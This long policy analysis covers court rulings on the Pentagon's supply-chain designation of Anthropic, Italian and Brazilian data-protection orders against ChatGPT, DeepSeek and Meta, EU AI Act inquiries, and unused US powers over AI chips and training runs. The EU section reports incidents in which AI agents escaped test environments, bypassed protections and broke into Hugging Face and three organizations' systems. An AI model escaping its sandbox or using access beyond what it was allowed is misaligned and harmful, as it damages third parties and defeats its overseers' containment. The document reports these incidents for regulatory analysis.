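Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside the section 3252 designation on August 27. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly during contract talks. The government argued that a company so insistent on its terms might turn to sabotage if it did not get them, but Lin found no evidence for that inference. She reasoned that if stubbornness were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the secretary could designate almost anyone he found difficult.

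The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on that statute's broader wording, in which "any person" includes a friendly supplier. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates how the product works. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the decision depended on what it did to the product, and he called such manipulation a "certainty" given its restrictions, as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

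Both interpretations can be correct. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under section 3252, according to the National Law Review, but he held that section 4713 did not require a bad motive. Hegseth could therefore lose under section 3252 for lack of an adversary and win under section 4713 on largely the same facts.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. decision, applying the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. Under that principle, a rule against hitting, kicking or otherwise touching other players would not forbid a handshake. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", Henderson took it to cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. Katsas replied that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent in the statute. The statute's wording partly supports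 him, because its lists also include extracting data and denying service, neither of which has to be malicious.

Henderson's stronger point is that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, which might also count as a supply-chain risk because it could "deny" the government access. The majority's definition probably covers every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. An agency head would still have to find the exclusion necessary, but the D.C. Circuit reviewed that finding leniently in Anthropic's case.

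The government's case is about who should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. case. In a statement published by the institute, its Joel Thayer argued that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk and forbid other contractors to use its product in Pentagon work.

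### How the courts read the evidence

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. But the evidence in California showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon installs it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Government lawyers stopped relying on the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version, so this danger was not urgent.

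The D.C. majority focused on how Anthropic trains Claude before installation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as MeriTalk reports, so a defense system that relied on Claude might fail to engage as expected. This could happen even if Anthropic had no remote control, because a refusal learned in training stays with the model wherever it runs. Testing should catch the obvious refusals, though perhaps not every rare one. At the oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every large language model, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

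Two incidents mattered in both cases. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software vendor questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Katsas thought the incidents gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Lin did not think they gave any reason to expect sabotage. Both conclusions are defensible, since a supplier can be unreliable without being hostile.

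The courts also disagreed about milder measures. The Northern District of California found no sign that Hegseth had considered any, although ordinary purchasing rules would have let him remove Claude from national security systems. According to the National Law Review, Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow, costly review of each system that used Claude. He also doubted that the designation had done much more harm to Anthropic's reputation than ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have done. By then the company was reportedly valued at over $900 billion.

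The disagreement over notice is harder to attribute to the statutes, because the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee applies to both designations. Lin held that an American company with a large federal business was entitled to a hearing before the exclusion. In her view, the government had shown no urgency, and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote control if officials had asked. The D.C. majority held that a hearing afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. According to Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, the majority also considered any procedural failures harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had rejected a similar argument about section 3252, writing that Hegseth's commitment to the decision did not prove that better information could not have changed it.

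### Was the exclusion a punishment?

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. She concluded that officials wanted to make a "public example" of the company for criticizing them. Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties on social media before the department completed the required findings, and she thought this made little sense as a way to manage a security risk. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that a public example works by deterring others, and presumed that the intended audience was other AI companies and defense contractors.

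The D.C. majority found no causal link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy. The Pentagon had done business with the company through years of public statements about AI safety and kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. The majority concluded from this that the company's refusal to accept the contract term had caused the exclusion. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued talks, reasoning that officials were punishing the company in public while trying to reach a deal in private.

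The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Trump banned it at agencies with no military role or why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those broader orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion, which probably explains some of the difference between the two courts. Even so, the memo's complaints about the press are hard to reconcile with the view that the contract term was the only cause.

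### What the exclusion stopped

The surviving designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. In March, the department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors may not use them "as part of the performance of" a covered contract, but the National Law Review notes that this phrase is unclear. It might cover an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a military contract only indirectly. Because of this uncertainty, some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

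Companies outside defense work also feared associating with Anthropic. Before the California injunction, more than 100 business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated in a lawsuit that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The injunction prevented the full set from taking effect.

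The exclusion did not stop Anthropic from training new models or selling them to the public. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, the company announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It also gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June relied on a different legal power.

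A procurement ban is easier to impose when rivals are ready to take over. Within hours of the February 27 announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. The government was pressing Anthropic to loosen restrictions on the technology, so the exclusion is evidence that a government will act alone against an AI developer, but not that it will do so to slow AI down.

### The cases in late 2026

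The California ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and led to a permanent injunction, which also protects Anthropic against Trump's order to federal agencies. Judge Lin refused to delay the injunction, even by a week. The government had appealed her earlier preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After that ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in California.

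The section 4713 designation remains in effect, and the government needs only one valid designation to keep contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) makes a related criticism, faulting the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

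The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

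## Orders by regulators outside the United States

An Italian regulator blocked ChatGPT in Italy more than three years before the US order on Fable 5. It used the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR), which lets regulators ban the processing of personal data. Such a ban can make a chatbot unavailable throughout a country.

In 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority used a similar law to interrupt Meta's training of AI on Brazilians' posts. The EU also has a law written for AI, but by early December 2026 the European Commission had used it only to ask questions.

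### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, confirmed that strangers might also have seen users' names, email addresses, and the expiry date and last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

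The inquiry soon went beyond the leak to problems that fixing the bug would not have solved. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

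On March 30, ten days after the leak, the Garante's president issued an emergency order without waiting for the authority's board, which ratified it on April 8. The order took effect on receipt and temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It also gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked Italian users.

Negotiations started within days. OpenAI offered to meet on April 3, its top managers spoke to the board by video on April 5, and the company then asked in writing for the ban to end. On April 11, the board set nine conditions, published in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30 to get the ban suspended:

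- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training;
- show that notice to users in Italy before they registered or resumed using the service;
- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from third parties;
- let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
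- let users opt out of such training if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users in Italy their age and turn away minors.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and propose a proper age-verification system by May 31.

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day, according to ANSA (2023). The block had lasted about four weeks.

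The Garante got much of what it asked for, but the concessions were modest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis and added an opt-out form. It was still researching how to correct false statements about people. Its age check relied on the birth date that new users entered, and it admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed. The Garante did not make OpenAI delete or retrain any model, even though it had found no legal basis for the training. Perhaps it had little choice, since removing one country's data from a finished model is difficult.

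### The fine that a Rome court annulled

OpenAI was slower to meet the remaining conditions. For the media campaign, it placed an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in the newspaper La Repubblica, bought space in two papers and put up a web page. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not obtained its agreement on the content, as the order required. In June the Garante said the company's plans for newspapers and television were below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. In September OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to verify users' ages, which Yoti could do by checking an identity document or estimating age from a selfie.

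By then ChatGPT was back online and the Garante had lost its best leverage. It had reserved the right to take urgent action again, but it pursued a fine instead. It notified OpenAI of the alleged violations on January 26, 2024. On November 2 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It announced the decision in December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak, identify a legal basis before it started training, inform people properly, check users' ages or carry out the campaign the Garante had required in 2023.

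OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, Judge Damiana Colla of Rome's trial court annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost jurisdiction before issuing it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop". A company with its only EU establishment in one member state deals mainly with that state's authority, which leads cross-border cases and coordinates with the other states' authorities. OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Italian block. The Irish authority formally recognized it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante brought its charges.

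The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. It had sent Ireland the evidence on those that were continuing. Colla rejected the distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to that opinion, if a company acquires an EU establishment during a case, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The board wrote that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and Colla took this to mean it can also arise with completed ones. She added that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the nature of each violation to find out which authority could examine it. Other national authorities had already handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

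The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the next day, described the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. This is misleading if it suggests that the court cleared OpenAI, because Colla accepted the company's objection to jurisdiction without deciding its nine other objections, including those about the legal basis for training. The Garante has removed the decision from its website and says the removal is temporary.

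The suit did not concern the 2023 block, and the ruling probably leaves room for another one. Colla found that no exception to the one-stop shop justified the fine, but the exceptions she listed include the power of any national authority to take provisional measures when it considers them urgent. An Italian regulator facing another sudden leak could therefore still act quickly and alone, but it would usually have to leave the final penalty to the lead authority.

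The ruling also gives companies a reason to open an office in a country whose regulator they prefer, even in the middle of a case. But under the alternative, a company could face a separate case over the same practice in every member state.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was in this position when its chatbot gained millions of downloads within days in January 2025 (Garante, 2026). On January 28, the Garante asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected and how they used it in training. It gave them 20 days to answer (Garante, *AI*, 2025).

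The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante had only asked questions at that point, but it found that DeepSeek's app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores. People who had already registered could still use the chatbot through its website.

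On January 30, two days after its first letter, the Garante banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites the same GDPR power as the ChatGPT order. This time the violations included failing to cooperate, storing data in China without the required safeguards, and having no representative in the EU. The privacy policy was available only in English.

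The DeepSeek order was stricter than the one against OpenAI. The Garante called the ban "definitive" and set no conditions for lifting it, although it was still opening its investigation. The companies had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court. If they disobeyed, they faced fines and a criminal penalty.

The two companies' different responses probably explain much of this. OpenAI blocked Italian users, offered to cooperate and asked for terms. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it, which left nothing to negotiate. It is also harder to collect a fine from a company with no office in Europe.

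The order also does not apply to an Italian business that runs its own copy of a DeepSeek model, which is possible because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. The Garante banned only two companies from processing data.

### Brazil's suspension of training on personal data

Italy's orders shut down services whose models were already trained, while Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, intervened in training itself. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had changed its privacy policy so that from June 26, 2024 it could train AI on users' public posts. On July 2, the ANPD (2024) ordered Meta to suspend this use of personal data.

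The ANPD acted under Brazil's general data-protection law, using an emergency procedure for preventing serious or irreparable harm. A consumer group, IDEC, later said that its complaint had led to the order, according to the ANPD's *Nota Técnica 17* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil* reports that Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais, or about $9,000, for each day it failed to comply.

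The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's objections. Meta relied on legitimate interest, the legal basis the Garante had allowed OpenAI to use. But the ANPD reasoned that public posts and photos can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law does not accept legitimate interest for processing such sensitive data. The ANPD also thought that, even for other data, people who had posted for friends and family years earlier could not reasonably have expected Meta to train AI on it.

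Meta had also treated Brazilians worse than Europeans. It told EU users about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find the new policy for themselves. Brazilians had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The ANPD was particularly concerned about children. Companies may process a child's data only in the child's best interest, and Meta had not explained how training AI on children's posts would benefit them.

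Meta had five working days to certify that it had stopped. It asked the ANPD to reconsider, or at least to give it more time. On July 10, the ANPD refused to lift the suspension because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence. It gave Meta five more working days to certify, accepting that Meta could not technically confirm a full stop by the original deadline.

The ANPD and Meta settled the matter without a court ruling on the order. On August 30, the ANPD lifted the suspension for adults, 59 days after it began, and kept it for users under 18. In return, Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before the new processing began, make the opt-out form easier to reach, and replace identifying details with pseudonyms during the first phase of training. Meta started sending the notices on September 3, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*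 (2024).

Ignoring the order for all 59 days would have cost Meta about half a million dollars in daily fines, too little to explain why a company of its size complied. Meta had more reason to worry about a long conflict with the regulator in a country where Facebook had 102 million active users. The changes it accepted were also easy to make, since it had already made similar ones in Europe.

Meta resumed training before the ANPD had made a final decision on the main legal question, which was whether legitimate interest can justify AI training at all. The ANPD also did not explain in detail how Meta would keep minors' posts out of its training data. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it was unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' public posts before the suspension, and what would happen to that data if it had.

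### From questions to a ban under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over AI models, whether or not personal data is involved. The Commission's AI Office can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model through an API or even its source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though it does not have to take every step in turn.

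The main test of these powers since they took effect in August 2026 comes from incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models had bypassed an isolated cybersecurity test's protections, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in internal software, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

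Anthropic then reported three incidents involving its Claude models. Irregular, a company that ran cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be simulated, so Claude had real internet access. Claude broke into the systems of three organizations with fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on October 9. Following its advice, the AI Office asked both companies about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models, Punto Informatico reported. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organizations and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments. It sent two requests to each company and received their replies on November 24, according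 to KultureGeek.

In October, Punto Informatico described this as an investigation, but formal proceedings had not begun. In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, but might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not in itself restrict any model.

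The Commission has moved much more slowly than the Garante, which blocked ChatGPT ten days after a leak. It had less reason to hurry, since the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves and the Commission still had to find out what had happened. It also faces a harder legal question than the Garante did, because it must decide whether the Act's research exemption covers the incidents.

### The dispute over escaped models

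The companies could argue that the incidents happened during testing and are therefore exempt. The Commission official who spoke to Punto Informatico said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. That reading makes sense if the exemption exists because a contained experiment harms nobody outside the laboratory. It is harder to reconcile with the text, because the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model, and breaking into a website does not count as a release.

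The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which might help the Commission. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to stay inside one, so a court might hesitate to call an accidental escape a real-world test.

The Commission could also focus on the companies' conduct. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing a model, and to report serious incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so they are providers under the Act. They could argue that Article 55 applies only to the models they have released, but that defense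 would fail for any model in the tests that was already on sale. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which they committed to reducing risks, reporting safety incidents and correcting problems.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, it may have little use for a market ban. It cannot withdraw an unreleased model from the market, and banning a company's other models over a badly contained test would be hard to defend as necessary. A fine or a binding promise to improve containment would fit the problem better. Either would also be politically difficult, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

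### Training and capabilities

The ANPD's order against Meta comes closest to a government stopping a training run, but it restricted only one source of data, and Meta could continue training on everything else. Neither that order nor Italy's orders against OpenAI and DeepSeek were responses to a model's capabilities, since the regulators would have had the same objections to a much weaker model. The US order of June 2026 did respond to a model's capabilities, but it cut off access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones.

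None of these orders stopped a training run because of what the resulting model might be able to do. A government could still have done so through a confidential order, much as the US Commerce Department sends is-informed letters without publishing them. Chip controls can also keep a developer from starting a large run, though they restrict hardware rather than a particular model.

The pattern is partly due to limits in the law. Data-protection authorities can act against training only when it involves personal data, and EU and Chinese AI rules largely exclude unreleased models.

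Regulators also find it easier to learn about data than about capabilities. The ANPD could read Meta's plans in a public privacy policy before most of the training took place. To stop a run over dangerous capabilities, an agency would need to know that the run was happening and have some evidence of what the model would be able to do. Even developers often learn this only by testing the model during or after training.

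Data-protection law may still come to cover some capabilities. In a 2026 technical note on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, the ANPD wrote that the risks come both from the personal data used in training and from a model's ability to generate realistic images, voices and other likenesses of identifiable people. A regulator could use that reasoning to restrict a model for what it can produce, but it would not apply to a model's ability to find security flaws in software, because that ability does not depend on anyone's personal data.

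## Powers that were granted and never used

Two American measures would have covered frontier AI more broadly than any of these orders. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a reporting duty that would have given the government notice of very large training runs before they began. The Trump administration abandoned both measures in 2025, before either had taken full effect.

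### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere, with terms that depended on the destination. Most countries fell into a middle tier with a cap on chip imports. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a country could raise its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington, and a provider could do so by meeting security and reporting standards. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not get advanced chips. The rule also included the first US export controls on model weights, which applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

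On May 13, two days before the deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement staff not to apply it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

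The department then took 18 months to remove the rule from its regulations. It sent a draft replacement to other agencies on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Business Today's *US Withdraws Proposed AI Chip Export Rule* (2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on November 19 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that it "has never been enforced". The rescission removed the worldwide chip license and the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

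The weights control was therefore still in the regulations on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used other provisions to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The weights control would have been of little use against a hosted model, but the episode shows that leaving one power unused doesn't necessarily mean a department is unwilling to restrict AI. Commerce had rejected its predecessor's control on models and still restricted a model a year later.

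The Diffusion Rule probably changed companies' behavior very little. Companies had four months to prepare for it, and the other party was in power for nearly all of that time. A cap with a known starting date also gives buyers a reason to order chips early, which would work against the rule's purpose. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the older license requirements for chips bound for China stayed in force throughout, and that the bureau reminded exporters of this in May 2026.

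### The duty to report large training runs

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful general-purpose models. The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. The Act separately lets the president allocate scarce goods, and that power might support an order against a training run.

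Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in January 2024 that companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results, as quoted in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*. On January 26, the department took the narrower step of sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security later called the survey a pilot.

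The bureau proposed a continuing duty in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. Every quarter, a company would have had to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that it planned for the next six months, and any very large computing cluster it was acquiring. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, ownership of the weights and the results of safety tests. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the threshold in Biden's order was higher than the computing used for virtually any existing model.

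The Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had reported their plans to train powerful models, their large computing clusters and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. But a rule requiring quarterly reports was still only a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation immediately halted work under the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

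The government therefore received answers to a one-off survey but never got an ongoing record of which companies were about to train which models. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company reported something alarming or whether officials acted on it. The full reporting duty would have given officials up to six months' notice of a training run, but no power to stop it.

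The proposal seems to have met little resistance from the companies it covered. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, reports that Anthropic asked to file twice a year instead of quarterly, and that OpenAI wanted standardized questions and limits on how the government used the answers. Neither objected to mandatory reporting itself. Leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so the requirement might not have changed their conduct much. It would mainly have let the government choose the questions and punish a company that refused to answer.

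### Three older powers

Both AI measures were too short-lived to show what happens to a power that remains in law for decades. Lawyers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, have catalogued powers that have lasted that long, the special powers available to a US president in a national emergency under a framework that Congress passed in 1976. As of September 2019, the center counted 136 such powers and found that 67% had apparently never been invoked. Elizabeth Goitein, who oversaw the research, put the share at nearly 70% in her Senate testimony, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024). The catalogue has since grown to 150 powers.

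Legal obstacles can't explain most of this disuse, because 96 of the 136 powers required only the president's signature on an emergency declaration. Many were of little use to begin with. One lets members of the Coast Guard act as notaries, and another concerns an island in the Panama Canal Zone that the United States no longer controls. Neither is likely to have changed anyone's behavior while unused. Goitein attributes much of the remaining disuse to presidential self-restraint. Until 2019, presidents declared emergencies mostly to impose economic sanctions, and the few other declarations followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks.

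Officials' restraint in using their powers can end quickly. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts nine emergency declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term. Trump also invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which presidents had used only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. Officials also find new uses for familiar laws. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* gives two examples. In 2019, Trump used a military construction statute to fund a border wall, and in 2022, Biden used a law on relief for soldiers with student debt to try to cancel the debts of tens of millions of people. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was also a new use of a familiar power, since officials already used such letters for chips.

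Title III of the Helms-Burton Act went unused for more than two decades because presidents kept suspending it. Congress passed the act in 1996 to tighten the US embargo on Cuba. Title III lets Americans whose property the Cuban government confiscated sue companies that profit from it, many of them foreign. The act lets the president suspend the right to sue for six months at a time. President Clinton did so immediately, and every later president renewed the suspension until 2019. That January, the State Department announced a review. It then allowed suits against certain Cuban entities from March 19 and against anyone from May 2, according to White & Case's *US Lawsuits Commence against Non-US Persons for Confiscated Cuban Property*.

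The threat of lawsuits may have deterred some investors during those 23 years. Clinton's approach put companies "on notice" that they might one day face lawsuits (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *End of Suspension of Title III of the Helms-Burton Act*, 2019). Richard Feinberg, who studies Cuba's economy, argued that the threat had a chilling effect even if the suspension continued (The Cuban Economy's *Foreign Investment in Cuba Might Be at Risk if U.S. Allows Lawsuits*). But foreign companies had invested billions of dollars in Cuba by 2001, some of it before the act (PBS, 2001). Any deterrence may also have come partly from another part of the act, which the government was using to bar executives of the Canadian mining company Sherritt from the United States.

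When the suspension ended, claimants filed fewer lawsuits than expected. The US government had certified nearly 6,000 claims to confiscated property, but only about nine suits were filed in the first ten weeks, according to Arnold & Porter's *Calm Before the Storm?* (2019). The plaintiffs "have not done well", according to the title of a later review, Horizonte Cubano's *Four Years Since the Triggering of Title III of Helms Burton*. Companies that had stayed away from Cuba may have overestimated the legal risk.

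Australia's news bargaining code is a clearer case of an unused power that changed behavior. Parliament passed the code in February 2021 to make large technology platforms pay publishers for news. It lets the treasurer designate a platform, which must then bargain with publishers. If they cannot agree, an arbitration panel chooses one side's final offer. Google signed deals with several large publishers shortly before the vote. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week and restored it after the government promised amendments. It also signed deals with publishers. A Treasury review in late 2022 counted more than 30 agreements, although the treasurer had not designated any platform.

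The effect faded once a platform was willing to give up news. In March 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. Designating Meta might have led it to remove news from its services, as it had already done in Canada. In December 2024, the Australian government instead proposed a charge on large platforms that refused to make deals, even if they removed news.

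### Why governments leave powers unused

A change of government best explains what happened to both AI measures. Biden's officials gave the Diffusion Rule a deadline that fell almost four months after he left office, and Trump revoked the reporting order on the first day of his second term. Bullock had predicted that the reporting duty would last unless the next administration changed course. But a new president does not always reverse the old policy. Trump continued to suspend Title III for the first two years of his first term before he let the lawsuits begin.

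**Cost to the government's own economy** was one of two official reasons for dropping the Diffusion Rule, along with diplomatic harm. The department's later conduct makes cost less convincing as a full explanation. In March 2026, it promised not to repeat Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people familiar with its own draft told Reuters that the draft also seemed quite burdensome. The eventual replacement for Biden's rule also imposed new license requirements. Cost probably mattered, but the administration seems to have accepted it more readily for controls it had designed. Cost explains even less about the reporting duty, which the bureau expected to take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies.

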